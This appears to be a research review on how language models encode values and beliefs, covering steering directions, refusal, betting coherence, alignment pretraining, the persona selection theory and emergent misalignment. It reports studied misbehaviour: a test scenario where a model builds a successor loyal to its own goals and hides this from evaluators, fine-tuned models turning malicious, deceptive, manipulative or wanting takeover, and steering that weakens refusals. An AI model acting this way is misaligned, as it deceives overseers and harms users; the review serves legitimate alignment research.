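Reward models can also inherit values from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training method were identical, and the researchers traced it to the original language models. Fulay and colleagues' reward models might have inherited a political lean in the same way.

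Reversing the labels in the truth datasets would help show why the reward models lean left. If they inherited the lean, they should keep it when researchers train them to prefer falsehoods. If the underlying models link truth with left-leaning views, the new reward models should lean right. A lean due to style would also reverse, but researchers can check for that with the simple word-based model.

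A language model's political lean is hard to edit without changing other things. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a partisan direction inside a language model. Steering along it reverses the model's stance, but also changes its rhetoric and makes it mention politicians and institutions that suit its new side. The direction therefore seems to combine a political stance with knowledge of who says what. Edits can also spread between topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this by training models on one political topic at a time, and distinguishes general "political neurons" from topic-specific ones.

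### Values with and without a prompt

A model may express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, investigated whether the same mechanism is responsible in both cases. They studied ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, achievement and power. They used 26,334 queries from real users to collect a model's answers with and without a prompt describing a value, and another model judged which answers expressed it. They subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. This gave them one direction for the "intrinsic" value, which appears without a prompt, and one for the prompted value.

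The two directions overlap. To find what was unique to each, the researchers removed the part of it that pointed along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5 7B with the whole directions and with the unique parts, and measured how far its answers to a questionnaire moved towards the value on a six-point scale. These are averages over ten values and five languages:

| Direction | Effect of the whole direction | Effect of the unique part |
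| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.47 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.62 |

The part that the two directions share seems to represent the value itself. The shared directions for the ten values form roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with benevolence close to universalism and opposite achievement. Han and colleagues derived the directions from English text, but the directions also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

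The part unique to the intrinsic direction makes the model's wording more varied. The part unique to the prompted direction makes the model repeat keywords and follow instructions more closely, even in tasks like translation that have nothing to do with the value, and can make it follow instructions it would normally refuse. A developer who used the prompted direction to strengthen benevolence might therefore also make the model more obedient.

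An edit based on one direction can also miss the other. Suppose a developer finds the direction for power in unprompted answers and removes it. The unique part of the prompted direction would remain, and in the questionnaire that part had almost three-quarters of the whole direction's effect. The model might not express the value in ordinary tests but still express it strongly when a user asked it to. This is a prediction, because Han and colleagues added directions instead of removing them. An edit to the prompted value could also miss much of the intrinsic one, since both unique parts kept about half of their direction's effect when the model answered in its own words.

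### Judging harm and refusing to help

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that language models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. Changing a model's tendency to refuse mostly leaves its judgement of harm unchanged, including when the change comes from further training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to newer models that reason before they answer. In one of them, the directions representing harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular.

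The patients with vmPFC damage similarly rated a food as unappealing but kept pressing the key that delivered it. Someone who edited a model and then counted only its refusals might conclude that the edit had changed what the model classifies as harmful, when only its behaviour had changed.

### What a sound edit has to show

An edit should change its target value more than a random edit of the same size does. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that steering along the harmfulness direction seemed to change a Llama model's judgements, but the effect did not reproduce when the researchers matched the steering strength and compared it with a random direction. Zhao and colleagues' result implies that researchers should also measure the model's judgement and behaviour separately.

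Editing a value should leave a model's factual accuracy unchanged. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) tested this for directions that represent character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The researchers trained two models on data that gave them bad traits. Subtracting a trait's direction after training reversed the change but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Adding the direction during training instead kept the trait from developing, with little or no loss on the exam. This works because a model that already gets the trait from the added direction doesn't have to learn it to fit the data. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the trait disappears too.

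Han and colleagues used the same exam to decide how strongly to steer, and accepted any loss of less than 5 points, so a model could lose a good deal of knowledge and still meet their limit. Sternberg's argument about positive evidence also implies that showing accuracy has not changed takes a large test. Suppose an edit turns 5% of the model's answers from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would be about ±6 percentage points with 100 questions and about ±2 with 1,000.

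Even a large general test could miss damage to beliefs closely related to the edited value. For instance, after an edit that makes a model care less about animals, researchers should ask it whether pigs feel pain. If it now says they don't, the edit has changed a belief as well as a value.

An edit should also leave the model's other values unchanged, but Cho and colleagues' repair improved judgements of price and grammar while worsening moral ones. Schwartz's circle can help developers predict some of these side effects. Strengthening benevolence, for example, may also strengthen universalism and weaken achievement. Other connections are harder to predict. Training a model on an Anthropic dataset containing mistaken answers to maths questions made it malicious, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Cho and colleagues suggest that narrow training can have such broad effects because models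 already represent different kinds of good and bad close together, but they have not yet tested this.

Finally, the change should carry over to situations that the developer didn't use to make the edit. Han and colleagues' results show why these should include conversations with and without a prompt about the value, free-form answers, and other languages. The situations should also include other personas, since Gilg and colleagues' preference direction partly carried over to characters created by a prompt but hardly at all to one created by training. Edits made by training a model on documents need the same checks, because a model may learn to describe a value correctly without acting on it.

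## Whether language models' bets match the probabilities they state

A model may also state a belief without acting on it. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model by giving it the same evidence several times, changing only the payoffs, and checking whether one probability explains all of its choices. If the model keeps its beliefs separate from its utilities, higher stakes should change its choices but not the probability it assigns to the event. Because choices alone can't determine both beliefs and utilities, researchers in most of these experiments tell the model what each outcome is worth and assume that its utilities match those values.

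### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose a model has to decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, which the patient has with probability $p$. Screening a healthy person is a false alarm, with cost $c_F$, and failing to screen an ill one is a miss, with cost $c_M$. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_F$ for screening and $p\,c_M$ for not screening, so screening is better when

$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

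If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is one tenth.

A bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise has the same threshold. If $p$ is the probability of illness, the bet is worth $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. A model that puts the chance of illness at 60% should accept, since the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. It would have a reason to decline only if losing 1 point were more than 1.5 times as bad for it as winning 2 points was good.

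Offering a model bets with different payoffs can narrow down the belief behind its choices. If it risks 1 point for a chance to win 9, but not for a chance to win 4, it is acting as if the probability of winning were between 10% and 20%. If it also says the probability is 60%, either it isn't acting on that number or it doesn't value points as instructed.

### One hidden number behind 16 answers

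*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports a test of this kind on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether people in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases.

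The researchers used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, and in one they asked for a decision without giving any payoffs. In the other twelve, they asked for a decision at one of four thresholds (33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%), which they expressed as a probability above which to act, as the relative severity of the two errors, or as a bet.

The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. This number is the average of the probabilities the model would state, and it also sets the chance that the model acts in response to prompt $j$:

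$$\log\frac{P(\text{act}_j)}{1 - P(\text{act}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The chance of acting always rises with $z$. For each prompt, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the value of $z$ at which the model acts half the time, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the chance rises around that value. If a model's answers to different prompts were unrelated, no single $z$ could predict them.

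The researchers estimated $z$ from the three statements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. They tested both sets of predictions on cases they had not used for fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. For the best models, the one probability they gave as a number had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Allowing a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions for any group of models.

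This is good evidence that capable models use something like a single probability, but the payoffs tested only part of the range of probabilities. No threshold was above one third, so a model that gave an event a 40% chance should have made the same twelve choices as one that gave it 90%. This matters little for kidney disease, which about 18% of the patients had, but more for Werewolf, where the player in question was a werewolf about 48% of the time.

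The model's training also doesn't fix the probability in advance. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Tests of whether a model keeps the same belief when the payoffs change therefore have to allow for the model possibly reaching a different belief each time it reasons.

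### The same belief on different scales

Weaker models often acted at different probabilities depending on whether the prompt described a threshold, two costs or a bet, even when the three were equivalent. They were often less likely to act when the prompt described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra acted at probabilities much closer to the thresholds it was given, and the framing made little difference.

Yet a single hidden probability estimate could still explain some of the weaker models' contradictory answers. Suppose the prompt sets the threshold for screening a patient at a one-third chance of illness, but a model screens above 20% and takes the equivalent bet only above 50%. If it puts a patient's chance of illness at 30%, it will screen the patient and decline the bet. An observer who knew that estimate and the model's two thresholds could predict both choices. Similarly, a model that says 60%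 and turns down a bet at 2 to 1 may have a single belief that it translates inconsistently into percentages and bets.

This interpretation is generous to the models because each prompt has its own fitted threshold, which can hide any consistent mistake a model makes about payoffs. In a stricter test, the researchers predicted choices in a new framing from the stated payoffs alone, and the predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. The researchers also point out that the reluctance to bet could be risk aversion, which would reflect the models' utilities rather than a mistake.

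### Information that the stated probability leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the probabilities that models state without assuming that the models accept the payoffs in a prompt. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If that number reflects everything the model knows about their risk, the patients it diagnoses with the disease should have it no more often than the ones it doesn't. If they do have it more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

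The argument works for any utilities, including Ben's, that depend on the action and the true diagnosis but not on other details of the patient. It also works for models that choose partly at random.

The researchers used four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. In one conversation the model gave a probability, and in another it made a diagnosis, ruled one out or deferred. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how badly, the researchers measured how much better they could predict the true diagnosis if they knew the model's action as well as its stated probability:

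| Model | Average reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

For three of the four models, then, the stated probability left out little on average, and even that may not be knowledge the model failed to report. The probability and the action came from separate conversations, so the model may have reached a slightly different estimate in each. In that case, the action would help predict the diagnosis even if the model reported its belief perfectly each time, because two imperfect estimates are more informative than one.

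A second requirement is that as the stated probability rises, a model should move towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it. The researchers also told the models that they would score their stated probabilities by squared error, which rewards honest answers, and asked for the probabilities again. A change of incentive shouldn't affect a belief. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed considerably more.

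Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests means only that the stated belief has not been disproved. For example, a model that halved every probability before reporting it would pass, because the halved numbers carry the same information as the originals.

### Training models to keep their beliefs when the stakes change

Some of the same researchers then tried to train small models to make this separation. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) used six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. The model first estimates the probability that the student will drop out. In a new conversation, it is told that unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, then states the probability again and decides whether to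 intervene. To minimize the expected cost, it should intervene if the probability is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

This design separates two mistakes. A model may change its belief when it sees the payoffs, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the belief it has just stated. Before training, the models made both. When they answered without reasoning, their stated probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. The shift is the more direct sign that values and beliefs are entangled, because only the payoffs had changed.

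The researchers trained each model to repeat its original estimate and choose the action that followed from it. They never told it what had happened to the student, so the training could make the model more coherent but not better informed. Afterwards, the excess shift in belief was only 2 to 12 points, and fewer decisions contradicted the stated probability.

How well these gains carried over depended on what was new. On new subjects, the models' beliefs shifted two to three times as much as on familiar ones, but the rate of wrong decisions was within 3 percentage points of the familiar rate in five of the six models and lower in the sixth. When the payoffs came in a new form, such as an insurance decision, beliefs shifted by at most 2 points more, but many more decisions were wrong. On types of payoff that the training had left out completely, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the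 stated belief. By Sternberg's criterion, this suggests that keeping a belief steady and applying utilities to it are partly distinct processes, though it doesn't show that they use different parts of the network.

Training the models to write out the calculation gave the best results on familiar forms of payoff, with errors below 2% in three models. On unfamiliar forms, three models did worse after this training than they had before it, when they were only prompted to reason.

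The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence. When untrained models answered without reasoning, they correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which, only 11–43% of the time, so they often made decisions without the utilities they needed. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, but models trained to spot missing costs made more mistakes when both costs were there. In five of the six cases, the best system used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide.

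### Lotteries over things a model cares about

A harder test than these experiments, which supply the utilities, is whether a model can combine beliefs with utilities of its own. Mazeika and colleagues ran this test with utilities they had fitted to models' choices between outcomes. They added lotteries to the list of outcomes, fitted a utility for each lottery in the same way, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's possible results.

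Some lotteries were explicit, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others were implicit, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, where the model has to judge how likely each candidate is to win. For both kinds, the gap between the fitted utility and the expected utility was smaller in more capable models. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between the gap and a model's score on the MMLU exam was −0.68.

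The implicit lotteries are more relevant here because no prompt gives the probabilities, so the model can't just multiply the numbers it sees. However, a small gap is only strong evidence if the possible results differ a lot in utility. If a model values two candidates' victories at 1.0 and 1.2, the expected utility is 1.1 when they are equally likely and 1.02 when the first is nine times as likely as the second. The gap could therefore be small even if the model were badly wrong about the odds.

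Mazeika and colleagues also found that the larger a model was, the more it valued situations for what they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities of moving from one situation to another with unrealistic ones. That fits the idea that the models' beliefs about consequences affect their preferences.

### Attitudes to risk that depend on the wording

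If a model has stable utilities, its attitude to risk shouldn't depend on how the odds are worded in a prompt. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models chose almost as if they were maximising their expected winnings, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 between their choices and those of a perfect maximiser. For the leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. Their choices changed with the order of the options, whether the prompt described gains or losses, and whether it included a request for an explanation. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference, though the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

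Reasoning models are less stable when the payoffs aren't numbers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on matters such as medical treatments and investments. Describing a 60% chance of success as a 40% chance of not succeeding changed the advice in 32.4% of cases. Almost all changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stable models in the gambling experiment, changed its advice in 32.6% of cases. The gambles had payoffs in dollars, while these prompts described benefits and harms in words, so the advice also depended on how much importance the models assigned to each. In a smaller test, restating the probabilities in one standard form reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

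*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured which percentage each model treated as equivalent to phrases like "highly likely", then replaced percentages with those phrases. For most models, the general attitude to risk changed little, but loss aversion, the extra weight given to losses, changed more. Loss aversion is a feature of utility, so rewording a probability shouldn't affect it. The researchers had prevented the models from calculating expected values, and prospect theory described two of the seven models' choices poorly even when probabilities were percentages.

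A model can also make a bad decision by consistently acting on a false belief. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The models mostly accepted a contract if their stated chance of success was above some threshold, but they all overestimated their chances. The researchers also derived a utility function for each model and found that utility rose with profit, but this adds little because their method gives that result for any threshold between 0 and 1.

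After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts, but its stated chances of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, which is part of the model's utility function. Alternatively, its beliefs may have changed more than the probabilities it stated. We can't tell from its choices which explanation is right.

These experiments all use fairly simple decisions, but *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) studied games in which players have hidden information. The actions of a Qwen and a Mistral model matched their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but an OLMo model's actions didn't. The prompts may explain part of the mismatch, because the one that asked for beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable and the one that asked for actions didn't describe the opponent.

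### Where the separation might be

Coherent choices show that a model acts as if it had separate beliefs and utilities, but they don't show how it stores them. A network with one unit carrying $p + u$ and another carrying $p - u$ could choose just as coherently as a network with one unit for $p$ and another for $u$.

The separation between belief and payoffs might exist only in the model's written reasoning. Every prompt in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asked the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate, work out the threshold from the payoffs and compare the two. It could do this even if the network didn't represent the belief and the payoffs separately. Reasoning this way would also explain why training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter so much.

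Incoherent choices are just as hard to interpret, because a model may have an accurate belief and a clear instruction about payoffs but fail to combine them. The patients with vmPFC damage showed a similar failure when they kept pressing the key for a food they no longer wanted.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) measured Gemma 2 9B's risk preferences with 3,000 choices between gambles and fitted directions in its activations to the results. Steering along these directions made the model choose riskier or safer gambles. It also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, although steering affected choices most in late layers and ratings most in earlier ones. Steering may therefore have changed the model's beliefs about danger as well as its risk preferences. This is uncertain because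 a high risk rating could reflect either the probability of harm or its severity. Asking the model for the probability of an injury, instead of a risk rating, would help to separate the two.

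## How text about AI systems changes a model's conduct

Descriptions of how AI systems behave can change what a model prefers, as can steering and training on choices. A language model is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which includes a lot about AI, from research papers to stories about murderous robots. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as a helpful assistant.

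### Documents about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect a model's choices. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to replace them. The remaining two got ordinary text plus invented news reports, papers, textbook chapters and stories, which made up about 1% of their training data. One of these two got documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the other got documents in which they behaved well, often after considering behaving badly.

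The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended, but would have helped with almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers asked each question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, because small models often favour whichever option comes first.

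They generated documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, about 2,800 per scenario for each kind of behaviour, and none for the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI | Before post-training: covered scenarios | Before post-training: new scenarios | After post-training: covered scenarios | After post-training: new scenarios |
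| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Ordinary plus bad AI | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Ordinary plus good AI | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

On the covered scenarios, the good-AI documents lowered the rate by 36 percentage points before post-training and by 22 points after it. All four models had the same post-training, which used more than two million example conversations.

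The bad-AI model's result is harder to explain, because after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that represents it clearly. But when they added the bad-AI documents only towards the end of pretraining, the models still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training.

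The good-AI documents also worked when they were added only in a final billion tokens, cutting the rate to 0.9% before post-training and 15% after it. By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that first-person reflections on values improved a model's answers to dilemmas about AI risk only if they were included from the start of pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether late additions survive different kinds of post-training.

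General ability fell slightly. The good-AI model averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on ordinary text, and it lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of science and one of physical common sense. Some of this may be chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. A model trained on the good-AI documents and filtered text did fine on both of those tests but lost 11 points in mathematics.

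The documents only described what AI systems do and contained no rewards or instructions to the model, yet they changed what the models chose. This is not very surprising before post-training, because the prompt told the model that it was an AI and the model predicted what would come next. Its answer was a belief about what an AI would do. A language model acts by producing the text it predicts, so changing that belief also changes its conduct. The effect persisted after post-training, even when the prompt didn't mention AI.

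The good-AI model may have learned how AI systems handle a certain kind of dilemma without acquiring a generally better character. The new scenarios shared the documents' themes, such as deception and seeking power. Stories about kind AI companions, set in situations unlike those in the test, had much less effect than the targeted documents. The good-AI documents also barely changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits.

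### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that would explain these results. To predict text written by and about people, a model has to represent what those people believe, want and tend to do. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and most of what users see is the model's prediction of what that character would say.

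Plain statements about the character can change its behaviour, which is part of the evidence for the theory. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The theory also fits Gilg and colleagues' finding that their preference direction in Gemma partly tracked the tastes of whichever character the prompt described.

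If the theory is right, an assistant's values are part of the model's world model. "The Assistant wants to be honest" would be the same sort of information as "Hamlet wants revenge", and the model would have no separate store of its own utilities. This resembles Millidge's proposal about human values. It also fits Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which new information about the world was enough to change the model's choices.

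Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. In a language model, the desire could be the tendency to output whatever text it predicts. That tendency is the same whichever character the model plays, so it can't explain why one assistant is kind and another cruel. Any difference between their values would then be a difference in the model's beliefs.

Values and other beliefs don't have to change together. Someone can learn that Hamlet forgave his uncle without revising anything they know about Denmark. But each of a character's traits is evidence about the others. Marks and colleagues mention a model that, after researchers trained it to use archaic bird names, also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. The training seems to have changed the model's picture of who was speaking, including that speaker's beliefs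 about geography.

Removing knowledge of bad behaviour would also differ from removing bad values. A novelist needs to understand cruelty to write a kind character who resists it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on little text about AI misbehaving, but it still chose the misaligned action more than three times as often as the good-AI model.

### Goals that may not belong to the character

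Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. On one extreme view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction) that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might one day stop.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system conceals what it knows but no character is lying, so a search for a dishonest character would find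 nothing.

Post-training can plausibly add goals, since networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go extremely well through reinforcement learning, without any characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals this way. But they also argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, so a model that can simulate thousands of goal-directed people is unlikely to develop another kind of agent from scratch. In their experience, the theory predicted behaviour at least as well after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025.

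The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain one of its proponents' experiments. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's text rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it strongly favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the version without post-training was usually close to even.

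Here a preference changed a prediction about a coin, which is a clear case of values and beliefs being entangled. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, those preferences may affect everything it writes, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Only the first would mean that the model has goals apart from any character. Other researchers have found features in post-trained models that are missing from the pretrained versions, though in one case they made up less than 1% of the total. It isn't known whether these features extend the Assistant character or represent something new.

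### Insecure code as a test

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that narrow training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

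The persona selection model explains it as an inference about the speaker. On a strict version of the theory, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. If the model sees response $y$ to request $x$, the probability that the Assistant is character $c$ becomes

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

With some invented numbers, two examples are enough to change the model's picture of the Assistant completely:

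| Character | Initial probability | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would write it about equally often. The examples then give no evidence about which character is writing, so the probabilities don't change. This matches experiments that Marks and colleagues report, in which the same code doesn't cause broad misalignment when the prompts ask for the flaws.

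With different numbers, the same explanation would also fit a different result. If careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious ones, the model should treat the Assistant as careless. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers estimated these probabilities from the pretraining text before running the experiment.

Tice and colleagues found that their good-AI documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This result may still be consistent with the theory. In the example, each flaw makes malice ten times as likely relative to carelessness, so making the malicious character ten times less likely at the start would delay the change by only one training example, and fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands.

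Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that emergent misalignment comes from the model switching to an evil persona. They used activations from models before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to be evil produced no consistent pattern, although in one of four models the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced the misalignment that training caused by about half on average.

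These results rule out a complete and permanent change of character, but the model may still infer who is speaking afresh in each conversation and be more likely to infer a malicious speaker when the prompt resembles its fine-tuning data. Another result is harder to reconcile with a single evil character. Li and colleagues found a misalignment direction in a model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

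### What happens to knowledge and honesty

If emergent misalignment changed only a model's values, its beliefs should stay the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with linear probes for truth in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They scaled the probe scores so that a model's false statements averaged 0 and its true statements averaged 1. After Llama 3.3 70B became misaligned through training on bad medical advice, scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Scores for false statements on neutral subjects hardly changed. Training a smaller model on insecure code raised scores for the same kinds of statement.

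Role-playing had much less effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to portray historical figures such as Darwin, it readily stated the false beliefs of their time, but the scores of those statements rose by only 0.05. When challenged, it stood by such statements 14% of the time, compared with 56% for the misaligned model. The misaligned model also reasoned from its false statements in 82% of cases when answering further questions.

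So the model seems to keep its ordinary factual knowledge, while its beliefs related to its new values change. The probe scores may overstate this change in beliefs, because endorsing a dictator is partly a value judgement, and Gilg and colleagues' results show that one direction can easily track both truth and preference. The model also reasoned from false claims, which is separate evidence that more than the probe's score had changed, though a model that consistently plays a villain might reason the same way.

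Training aimed at a model's beliefs can also change its values. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Some were nearly right and others were absurd, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and after the worst errors more than 60% were. The model's general abilities were largely intact. It had also kept much of its knowledge, since it still gave the true answer a higher probability when it had to choose between a true and a false one. But its activations had shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness.

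In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model a false version of one news event at a time. They produced the training answers either by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, or by giving it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The story led to less misalignment than the direct instruction for 11 of 12 events. With the direct instruction, the more strongly a truth probe still favoured the real event after training, the more misaligned the model was (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions).

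This result would be expected if the model infers a character from what it says, since a person who asserts something they don't believe is lying, and one who believes a false story is only mistaken. But the two sets of answers differed enough in wording for a simple classifier to tell them apart, so tone may explain part of the difference. Developers who update a model's facts should still check its values afterwards, especially if the model has learned to repeat the new fact without representing it as true.

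### Keeping a character's beliefs apart from reality

A model that simulates characters has to keep what they believe separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" to study how models do this. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. The "value" in the title means the content of a variable, here a colour, not how good something is.

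The researchers looked for a small set of directions that they could copy from one prompt into another to change the answer. If copying them from a prompt about a red cup turns "blue" into "red", they carry the colour. Directions found with questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well for questions about reality, keeping 87–95% of their usual effect in three families of models. The models therefore seem to use one store for both the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its real colour.

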